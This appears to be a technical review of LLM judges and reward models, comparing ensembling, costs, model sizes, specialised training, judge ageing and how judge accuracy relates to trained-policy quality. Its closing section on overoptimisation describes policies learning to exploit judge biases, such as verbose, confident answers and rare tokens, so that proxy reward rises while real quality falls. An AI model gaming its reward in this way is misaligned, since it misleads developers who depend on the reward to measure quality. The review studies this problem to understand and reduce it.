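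Much of the gain from ensembling comes from how the study treats ties. It counts a tie as wrong, and a judge with only ten possible scores often gives two good responses the same score. With one score per response, 20.4% of items ended in a tie, and the judge preferred a wrong response on another 7.9%. With eight scores per response, ties fell to 4.5% and wrong preferences rose to 14.0%. So of the 15.9 points of ties that disappeared, about 9.8 became right verdicts and 6.1 became wrong ones.

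If all of those ties were between the right response and one wrong one, coin tosses would have settled 8 points' worth correctly, so averaging did only about 2 points better than chance. Averaging's advantage over chance is larger if many ties involved three or four responses, or didn't include the right one. Either way, some of the apparent improvement in judgement comes from a finer scale, and a judge that could score from 1 to 100 might get part of that gain in one call. The early gains fit this explanation. Averaging two scores raised accuracy to 77.3%, although a majority vote between two verdicts can't improve on one, and averaging three captured about two-thirds of the full gain.

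The study's headline gain of 13.5 points is measured between two different models, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering once without criteria (72.3%) to Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight scores and criteria (85.8%). For GPT-5.4 alone, adding criteria and using eight scores raises accuracy by 11.9 points. Lail and Markham switched off extended reasoning throughout, so the results don't show whether eight short judgements are better than one long one.

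### Using disagreement to call a larger judge

Letting a small judge vote and calling a larger one only when the votes disagree can save money. This works if disagreement is a good sign of error. Lail and Markham tested it with GPT-5.4 mini and found that the spread of its scores was a poor signal. The AUC, the probability that an item the judge got wrong has a wider spread than one it got right, was 0.60, where 0.50 is no better than chance.

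That is another sign of shared errors, because a judge that makes the same mistake eight times looks confident. The best low-budget version of the scheme made more GPT-5.4 calls for responses whose scores varied more, and reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. GPT-5.4 mini alone, with eight scores, reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost.

### A small judge that votes or a larger one that answers once

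In the same study, GPT-5.4 mini costs 30% as much per token as GPT-5.4, for both reading and writing. The provider charges once for reading the prompt and separately for writing each judgement. If eight judgements cost 5.0 times as much as one, writing must account for about 57% of the cost of a single judgement and reading for 43%, since 0.43 + 8 × 0.57 is about 5.0. At 30% of the price, eight judgements from the mini model should cost 1.5 times as much as one from GPT-5.4. They actually cost 1.2 times as much, presumably because the smaller model writes shorter explanations.

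For that price, the mini model scores 79.2%, compared with 71.7% for GPT-5.4 answering once. Single scores produce many ties, so a fairer comparison lets the larger model vote too. It needs four scores per response to reach 79.4%, which would cost about 2.7 times the baseline (0.43 + 4 × 0.57). The mini model reaches nearly the same accuracy for less than half that price. With eight scores each, the larger model leads by only 2.3 points, a small gain for more than three times the price per token. Prices include the provider's margin, and neither model's size is public.

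We can roughly estimate the computation an open model uses, since a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each of two responses has 400. A scalar model reads the prompt twice, once with each response, for a total of 1,000 tokens, and writes nothing. A reasoning judge reads the prompt and both responses once, along with 100 tokens of instructions. That is also 1,000 tokens, but it might write another 1,000 for each verdict.

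| Judge | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar | 1,000 | 0 | 16 trillion |
| 8B reasoning, one verdict | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 trillion |
| 70B scalar | 1,000 | 0 | 140 trillion |
| 70B reasoning, one verdict | 1,000 | 1,000 | 280 trillion |
| 8B reasoning, 32 verdicts | 1,000 | 32,000 | 528 trillion |

On these assumptions, an 8B judge can give up to 16 verdicts before it uses more compute than a 70B judge uses for one. With 32 verdicts, it uses almost twice as much. Changing the order of the responses each time adds more compute, because the judge has to process them again. The J1 judges fit this example closely. On the correctness half of PPE, the 8B version with 32 votes would use more compute than the 70B version with one and still be 11 points less accurate.

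The two comparisons had opposite results because the gaps between the models differed. Repeated votes helped when the smaller model was nearly as good as the larger one and its single scores were coarse, but not when the larger model was much better at recognising correct answers.

Counting operations also makes reasoning judges look more efficient than they are, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another. OpenAI charges six times as much for a token that GPT-5.4 writes as for one it reads. In reinforcement learning, where a judge may grade millions of responses, writing out the reasoning can slow down the whole run. Chen and colleagues suggest having the policy write its next batch of responses while the judge grades the current one. If writing takes 60 seconds and grading takes 50, each round then takes 60 seconds instead of 110. However, the judge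 still uses as much computation, and the policy writes each batch before it has learned from the grades on the last one.

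## How do small specialised judges compare with large general chat models?

A well-trained reward model with 8 billion parameters can beat much larger chat models at picking the best response, but some chat models are better at judging mathematics. Size matters little when the judge has the correct answer in its prompt, but much more when it has to assess quality by itself. Fine-tuned judges lose some accuracy on responses from newer models and on questions outside their training data.

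### RewardBench 2, domain by domain

The best small judge in the published RewardBench 2 table is Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues compared it with chat models not trained for grading. They prompted each chat model in two ways, to pick the best of four responses and to rate each response separately, and reported the better result.

| Domain | Skywork-V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
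|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 66.3% | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| Math | 77.6% | 89.8% | 74.9% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Focus | 98.4% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Ties | 81.2% | 81.1% | 83.7% |
| Average | 84.1% | 79.5% | 76.5% |

Skywork leads Gemini by 4.6 points on average, and almost two-thirds of that lead comes from Focus. Without that domain the lead would be 2.0 points. The Allen Institute's own 8B reward models did far better in Focus when trained on Skywork's older pairs, so the Skywork model has probably had a lot of training in spotting off-topic answers.

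Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12-point lead in Math is about 22 of the 183 prompts, which is too many to attribute to chance. A model that can solve the problem can check the four answers directly, and Gemini is much better at math than an 8B Llama. Skywork's lead in Precise Instruction Following is only seven of 160 prompts, so it could easily be luck.

Specialisation alone doesn't produce this result. Three other 8B reward models in the table, including Skywork's own earlier one, average between 72.8% and 73.9%, below both chat models. Skywork's new data also gives a smaller advantage on another backbone, Qwen3-8B. That version averages 78.4%, above Claude Opus 4 but slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

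Large models can be specialised too. LMUnit, which Contextual AI built on a 72B Qwen model, averages 82.1% and has the table's highest Factuality score (87.2%). It trails the 8B Skywork model by 12 points in Precise Instruction Following and by about 5 in both Safety and Math.

### JudgeBench, and chat models from 2026

The smallest reward model from Liu and colleagues at Skywork, with 0.6 billion parameters, performs about as well as the leading chat models of 2024. It averages 70.9% across the seven tests they used, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o and 70.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On JudgeBench it scores 67.6%, ahead of GPT-4o (59.8%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (64.8%). Part of that lead may come from position bias in the chat models, which scalar reward models don't have.

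Those chat models are now two years old, and neither reasons at length before answering by default. Newer ones do much better on JudgeBench. Kimi-K3, from July 2026, exceeds 80% on both measures in *JudgeProfile*, while Skywork's Llama-based 8B model scores 80.0%. The two results come from different teams and possibly different scoring rules, so they show only that a current chat model roughly matches or outperforms the small specialist.

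In Lail and Markham's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 83.6% on the five RewardBench 2 domains other than Ties, using a hint about each domain and eight scores per response. Skywork's 8B model scores about 89% on the same domains without hints or repeated scoring, if every prompt counts equally. The small model therefore still seems to beat at least one chat model from 2026, though possible contamination casts doubt on all of Skywork's results.

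### Small judges that can see the answer

Small specialised judges differ from large chat models in both size and training. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) removes the difference in specialised training by testing only general models that were not fine-tuned for grading. It compares 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The task is simpler than choosing between responses. Two "student" models, a 32B Qwen2.5 and an 8B Llama 3.1, answered questions from eight datasets in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judge received the question, the correct answer and one student's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. A program produced the reference labels by extracting the student's final answer and comparing it with the correct one, as numbers, formulas or multiple-choice letters depending on the dataset. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts under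 each setting.

In one setting, the judge could write at most 10 tokens and was prompted to look only at the final answer and reply with one word. In the other, it could write up to 8,192 tokens and had to reason step by step before replying.

| Judge | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% |
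| Qwen3 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.6% | 87.2% |

From about 4 billion parameters up, size hardly matters here. With short answers, going from Qwen3's 4B model to its 14B model adds 1.9 points, or about 1 point per doubling, while going from 0.6B to 1.7B adds 16. The 3.8B version of Phi-4 is within 1.4 points of the 14B version.

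This is probably because the judge already has the answer. If the reference answer is 42 and the student's final answer is 41, the judge can reject the solution without doing any mathematics. DeepSeek-GRM also became far more accurate once its prompt included the correct answer, so most of the difficulty in judging such questions is in solving them.

The scores also make the judges look better than they are. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two students answered 95.5% and 82.5% correctly, so a judge that always replied "correct" would score about 89% on that dataset. The best judges improved on this, scoring between 92% and 97% on mathematics.

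On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, even the best judges reached only 76% to 80%. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense the questions require, but the judge can see which option is right, so it shouldn't need much. Errors in the program that extracts the students' answers would limit every judge to a similar score. Majority votes would not correct such errors, which fits the finding that juries of three good judges added only 0.06 points. Checking a few hundred of the HellaSwag labels by hand would show whether these errors are the cause.

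### When 8,192 tokens are worse than ten

Longer reasoning helped most judges on general reasoning but hurt most of them on mathematics. Of the thirteen judges that could work with either ten tokens or 8,192, eight did better on general reasoning with 8,192, and eight did better on mathematics with ten, in several cases by 2 to 7 points on a dataset. The largest gain from longer reasoning was on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Qwen3 4B's score there rose from 71.4% with ten tokens to 94.6% with reasoning.

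The mathematics result may come from the prompts rather than from what Laddha and colleagues call an overthinking effect. The short prompt instructs the judge to check only the final answer, which determines the label. A judge that works through the solution may find a faulty step and reject a solution with the right final answer, which counts as an error. A more careful judge can therefore score lower, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse at mathematics.

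Small judges agreed much less with larger ones when there was no correct answer to check against. The judges rated the overall quality of the 80 conversations in MT-Bench from 1 to 5. Two large models, GPT-OSS-120B and a 397B Qwen model, supplied the reference ratings. Phi-4, the best judge of correctness, came ninth, with a rank correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a model of the same size with extra training in reasoning, came first with 0.57.

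Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable automatic evaluation does not need large proprietary models. That may be true for checking answers against a key, but their comparison on the eight datasets includes no judge above 14B parameters, so it can't show how much a large model would add.

### Grading mathematical proofs

A proof is harder to check than a final answer, because a correct conclusion can follow from a bad argument. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Grayzel tested three cheap open-weight models and two leading chat models as judges on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 attempts at olympiad problems that human experts had graded from 0 to 7. The judges saw the problem, a reference solution and the attempt. They could give a grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 6 and 7 counted as passes.

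These are the results on 200 attempts that Grayzel had not used when choosing the judges:

| Judge | Agreement on pass or fail | Rank correlation with human grades | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.623 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.660 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.715 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.714 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.676 | $0.71 |
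| Fail everything | 71.5% | – | – |

Most attempts fail, so a judge that fails all of them already agrees with the humans 71.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the humans each award a pass, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A judge that marks everything as failing has a kappa of zero. For GPT-OSS-120B, $p_e$ is about 56%, so kappa is (0.875 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.72, compared with 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7.

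GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash therefore do about as well as the leading models on this decision. Grayzel tested this formally and ruled out a deficit of more than 5 points for either model. However, the order of the top models means little, because GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% was the best of four runs that averaged 85.1%. On all 1,000 attempts, it scored 84.2%, behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 87.3%.

The expensive models were better at ranking attempts by quality, with correlations with the human grades of about 0.71, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap ones. Filtering out bad proofs requires only a pass-or-fail judgment, but a training reward might need the finer ordering, where the larger models still have an advantage.

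The three cheap judges are not all small. GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion parameters, although it uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. Gemma-4-31B, which has the fewest parameters of the three, is 6 points behind Claude, a gap that chance does not easily explain. On the full set, Gemma passed too many attempts, and humans had failed 36% of the ones it passed.

Access to a reference solution again seems to explain much of the cheap judges' accuracy. Grayzel cites a concurrent study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without a reference solution trailed the leading models by about 10% in accuracy.

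### Current models as graders of agents

Many developers now need to grade *agents*, systems that hold a conversation and use software tools to complete a task. Graders often have no reference solution for how friendly or clear an agent was. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) tested 25 general models as judges of agents, including several models from July and August 2026.

The test pairs come from simulated customer service for airlines, banks, shops and telephone companies. The same agent did each task twice, with different instructions to behave well, acceptably or badly on one criterion (friendliness, clarity or solving the customer's problem). The run with instructions to behave better was labelled the correct choice. Two small models then compared the runs, and a pair was kept only if both picked that run. In samples judged by people, the majority agreed with the label on 73% of pairs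 before this filter and 85% after it. The final set has 1,000 pairs.

The judge scores the two runs in each pair separately, from 0 to 1. A pair counts as correct only if the better run scores higher, so ties count as errors. The last column in the table shows what each model's accuracy would be if its ties were broken at random.

| Judge | Accuracy | Ties | With ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
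| Claude Opus 5 | 85.1% | 4.1% | 87.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 83.6% | 6.0% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 79.4% | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.7% | 4.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.0% | 22.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 27.4% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 43.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 42.8% | 31.9% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36.8% | 56.9% | 65.3% |

The three smallest models came last, but more than half of the 48-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3 4B comes from ties. Qwen3 4B often gave both runs in a pair the same score. When its scores differed, it was right 85% of the time, although those were presumably the easier pairs. It also gave much higher scores, averaging 0.80 compared with 0.32 for Claude Opus 5, and used 17 different values compared with 69.

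Splitting the ties also puts Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and Gemma 4 31B level with GPT-5.6 Sol. The smallest models remain at least 16 points behind these three, so coarse scoring doesn't fully explain their lower accuracy. Across the 15 models with published sizes, accuracy rises with total parameters (rank correlation 0.73), but GPT-5.4 nano, presumably one of OpenAI's smallest models, scores slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

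The ranking of the top judges is somewhat uncertain, because humans disagree with about 15% of the labels and the pairs were filtered using two models, which favours judges that tend to agree with those models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97% on friendliness but 64% on clarity, where human agreement with the unfiltered labels was lowest. GPT-5.4 nano scored 74% on clarity.

None of the 25 models is a reward model. A scalar reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so fine-tuning a small model to output a scalar score would remove the ties. It is uncertain whether a reward model trained on ordinary chat data would judge long agent conversations well.

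### How much specialisation adds at a fixed size

The main objection to specialised judges is that a model trained on a fixed set of questions and responses may have learned that material instead of learning to judge, and the responses it has to grade keep changing as new models appear. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed experiments to measure this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

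The questions, all with known answers, came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 difficult mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 fields. Nine chat models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the models fell into two groups. The weak ones, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the strong ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, were right 42% to 50% of the time. The weak group represents older models and the strong group newer ones, but the match with release dates is approximate. Ministral 8B (October 2024) is in the weak group, while the slightly older Qwen2.5 7B (September 2024) is in the strong one.

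Each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, both by the same model, so a judge can't succeed by recognising which model wrote the better answer. GPT-4o wrote several judgements of each training pair, and the team sorted them into right and wrong by the known answer. They then trained three backbones, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B, in three ways: SFT on the right judgements, DPO on pairs of right and wrong judgements, and a combination of the two.

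Each method had two versions of the judge, one trained on responses from the weak group and the other on responses from the strong group. No judge was trained on responses from its own backbone. On DeepScaleR, each version had 70,000 training samples.

The scores are *consistent accuracy*. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it is right both times, so one that guesses independently each time scores 25%. This table shows the judges trained with the combined method, tested on mathematics problems that were not in their training data:

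| Judge | Responses in the test | Untrained | Trained on older responses | Trained on newer responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | older | 30.8% | 58.5% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | newer | 27.8% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | older | 33.8% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| Ministral 8B | newer | 29.1% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | older | 40.8% | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | newer | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

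The table separates the effects of specialisation and size better than any comparison with a commercial chat model can. On newer responses, up-to-date training adds 32 points to Ministral 8B and 33 to Mistral Small 24B. Using the 24B model instead of the 8B adds 9 points without this training and 10 with it. The trained 8B judge scores 23 points higher than the untrained 24B model. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, training adds about 21 points at either size, and using the larger model adds about 10.

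The gains from training would look smaller in ordinary accuracy, because some of them come from giving the same verdict when the two responses are swapped. The judging prompt also asks for only a verdict as the final output, so the untrained models may have answered immediately, while the trained ones had learned from GPT-4o to write an explanation first.

### Responses from newer models

Singh and colleagues measure ageing in two ways. Let $\text{Acc}_e(J_t)$ be the accuracy of a judge trained on responses of type $t$ and tested on responses of type $e$. Then

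$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{new}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

The 24B judge in the table has a FutureProof score of −6.2 points (65.2 − 71.4). Retraining it on newer responses raises its accuracy from 65.2% to 71.1%, a RefreshAdvantage of 5.9 points.

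In Singh and colleagues' mathematics tests, both trained judges and untrained models did worse on responses from newer models. The average drop was 3.6 points for the nine trained judges and 3.5 points for the three untrained models. Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges struggle with newer models, and FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of backbone and training method. But mistakes by stronger models are probably harder for any judge to spot, so a negative FutureProof is weak evidence that the training went out of date.

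RefreshAdvantage is the better measure because it compares two judges on the same test. It was positive in all nine cases, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points with an average of 4.1, and from 1.3 to 4.4 on MMLU-Pro. Training on older responses therefore lowers a judge's score by a few points, but a judge trained this way is still far better than an untrained one. The 24B judge trained on older responses keeps a 27-point gain on newer ones.

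On MMLU-Pro, the larger judge gained more from fresh data with all three methods, but on mathematics there is no clear trend with size. The paper's text says that larger judges benefit more, citing a gain of 7.6 points for the 24B model trained with DPO. Its table of scores lists that gain as 4.4 points and shows the 7.6-point gain for Ministral 8B with the combined method.

Judges trained on newer responses also performed well on older ones. On mathematics, they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on the older responses. A developer who can use only one set of training responses should therefore choose the newer one.

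### Questions outside the training data

Accuracy fell more on new questions than on new responses. The team compared the test on unfamiliar questions with a second test that paired questions from the training data with new responses. The 24B judge trained on newer responses with the combined method scored 81.3% on familiar questions and 71.1% on unfamiliar ones. The untrained model scored 37.7% and 38.0%, so the two sets of questions were about equally difficult.

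Of the 18 judges trained on mathematics, 17 did worse on questions that were not in their training data. The drop was largest for the 24B backbone, at up to 10.2 points, and usually smallest after plain SFT, which also produced the least accurate 24B judges. This is probably because the judges memorise answers. GPT-4o's judgements discuss the correct solution, so a judge trained on a problem for three epochs may have memorised the answer, and larger models memorise more. That would help a developer who grades the same questions repeatedly, but a test that reuses training questions would then overstate how well the judge works on new ones.

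Even the unfamiliar questions in these experiments came from the same dataset. The experiments never required a judge trained on olympiad mathematics to grade chat, code or safety, so they don't test the strongest version of the objection. Other studies suggest that the loss can be larger on such tasks. RM-R1's distilled judge, for example, lost almost 7 points on RMB after fine-tuning on verdicts alone.

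### What continued training repairs

Retraining a judge from scratch for every new generation of models is expensive. Singh and colleagues therefore also took judges trained with DPO on older mathematics responses and trained them for one more epoch on newer ones. They report that this largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch and adapts judges to old and new responses in a more balanced way.

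Their table of scores supports a weaker conclusion:

| Judge | Responses in the test | Older training only | Continued on newer | Newer training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | newer | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | older | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Ministral 8B | newer | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Ministral 8B | older | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | newer | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |
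| Mistral Small 24B | older | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

On newer responses, continuing to train an old judge gave Llama about half the benefit of a fresh start, Ministral none, and Mistral Small a sixth. In all three cases, a judge trained only on newer responses remained about 4 points ahead. The paper's claim seems to rest on a mix-up. It plots 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points as the remaining advantage of a fresh start, but these values match the continued judge's gain over the old one. A value near zero then means that the extra training achieved almost nothing, whereas the paper takes it to mean that continued training worked almost as well as a fresh start.

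The accuracy gap between old and new responses shrank for all three judges, but for Ministral and Mistral Small this was mostly because accuracy on older responses fell.

The extra training may have been too light. The continued judges trained on the newer responses for one epoch, while the fresh ones trained on them for three. The continued runs in the table also used a DPO setting that keeps a model close to its starting point. With a looser setting, Llama improved a little further on newer responses, to 38.4%, but Ministral and Mistral Small fell below their original scores. Training for longer on a mixture of old and new responses might work better, but Singh and colleagues didn't try it.

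## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

A more accurate judge trains a better model only up to a point. Very inaccurate judges train bad policies, but among reasonably accurate ones, benchmark accuracy is a weak predictor of how good the trained policy will be. It predicts best-of-N results much better. Larger judges led to better results in both studies below that measured the effect of judge size, although both used another model, rather than people, to assess the results.

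### How accuracy and usefulness come apart

A benchmark tests a judge on fixed pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning, the judge grades a policy whose responses keep changing to get higher grades. Suppose a judge slightly favours confident-sounding answers, and this causes the wrong verdict on only 3% of test pairs, so its accuracy could still be 95%. During training, confident answers get slightly higher grades, so the updates make them more likely. After enough updates, this bias may affect most of the grades, even though it had little effect on the benchmark score.

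This is called overoptimisation. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists verbose, confident answers and rare tokens that happen to score well as typical symptoms. The training run looks healthy because the reward keeps rising, but results on other evaluations peak and then decline.

Purely random errors wouldn't cause a decline. Suppose a judge's score is a response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. Choosing responses by their scores then improves true quality by only a share $s$ of the improvement in score:

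$$s = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Wen and colleagues relate this share to accuracy. Their integral simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

About 10% of the improvement in score is real when the judge is 60% accurate, half when it is 75% accurate, and about 90% when it is 90% accurate. Under these assumptions, a more accurate judge always produces a better policy, and further optimisation never makes the policy worse. In practice, further optimisation does make policies worse, so judges' errors must follow some other pattern. They may be very large for a few responses, or concentrated in the kinds of response that the policy learns to write.

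### The gap between proxy and gold reward

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to grade responses throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy for a proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model.

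The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of how far the policy had moved from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, then

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that improvement. Both values differ between the two methods.

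For best-of-N, the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$ and the gain there is 1.25. At twice that distance, the gain is zero. With a judge whose $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy could move twice as far before the peak and would gain twice as much.

For best-of-N, the distance can be calculated from the number of responses, because the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The divergence is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues proposed their formula relating reward to distance after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

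Larger proxies gave better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at every size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came almost entirely from a smaller $\beta$. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. With more, the larger ones generally improved faster. Making four passes over the same data brought none of the improvement that came from having four times as much.

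A larger policy gained less from the same reward model, probably because it started out better. But it didn't overoptimise more. The gold scores of a 1.2B and a 6B policy peaked when each had moved almost the same distance from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally useful, whatever their size and training data. This would make accuracy a good guide, but their held-out pairs were closely tied to the task, because the policy wrote the responses and the gold model labelled them. A public benchmark uses other models' responses and other labellers' preferences.

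Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score.

### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, $K$ is the divergence allowed between the optimised policy and its starting point, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of response quality, the largest possible gain is roughly

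$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula comes from the fact that, if quality is normally distributed, the best of $n$ random responses exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ when $n$ is large. A policy with a divergence budget of $K$ can in effect choose among $e^K$ responses. But $M$ comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ responses, of which a share $p$ is relevant to the prompt. The smaller of $e^K$ and $2pM$ therefore determines the gain. Letting the policy move further doesn't help, and may hurt, if the judge doesn't have enough data to guide it.

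The returns from extra data therefore diminish quickly. If $p$ is 1 and data is the limiting factor, increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about 11%. Raising it by another 10% would take more than 4 million comparisons in total.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold model and trained scalar proxies from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the gold model scored its choices.

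For the 0.6B proxy, the formula's square-root dependence on data explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. A gain proportional to $\log M$ fitted almost as well (99.0%), while a straight line explained only 57%. The square-root version outperformed $\log M$ more clearly for the two larger proxies. When the team added random noise that changed a third of the labels, the formula still explained 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies.

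The formula holds separately at each of the three model sizes, but it has no term for size, so it can't be used to calculate how many extra comparisons would match the gain from a larger judge. It also covers only the quantity of data. Skywork's much larger gains came mostly from better labels, and this experiment changed label quality only by adding random noise. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy. They used best-of-N and a method that reweights a fixed set of responses, so they didn't test the proxies on text from a policy that had learned to exploit them.

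### Best-of-N follows the benchmark, PPO mostly doesn't

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict a reward model's results in actual use. For best-of-N sampling, they generated 16 responses per prompt with the Tülu 3 8B SFT model, on seven benchmarks that include mathematics, coding and factual questions. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

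Choosing among 16 responses puts little optimization pressure on the judge, and the responses are the same whichever judge scores them. The task is therefore close to what RewardBench 2 measures. The correlation might be lower with a stronger policy. When Malik and colleagues generated the responses with stronger models, more of the 16 were correct, so the choice of judge mattered less and the results were a weaker measure of the judge's quality.

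They also trained policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the classic reinforcement-learning algorithm for this purpose. Like GRPO, PPO limits each update and usually penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. But PPO uses a second network to predict the policy's expected score, whereas GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt. The PPO update makes a response more likely if its score is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower.

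Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averages 54.1 on nine tasks. This table shows seven of the 17:

| Reward model built on | Training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B RL | Tülu and Skywork | 68.7% | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6% | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8% | 48.0 | 60.2 |
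| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, reversed labels | 42.0% | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, reversed labels | 6.1% | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7% | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9% | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the 17 reward models were reasonably accurate, came from the same line of models as the policy, and had trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 68.7%, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the second least accurate of the nine. Across the nine, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results is about −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

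Accuracy does matter at the low end. The three reward models trained on data with reversed labels led to clearly worse policies, and the worst of them left the policy 16 points below where it started.

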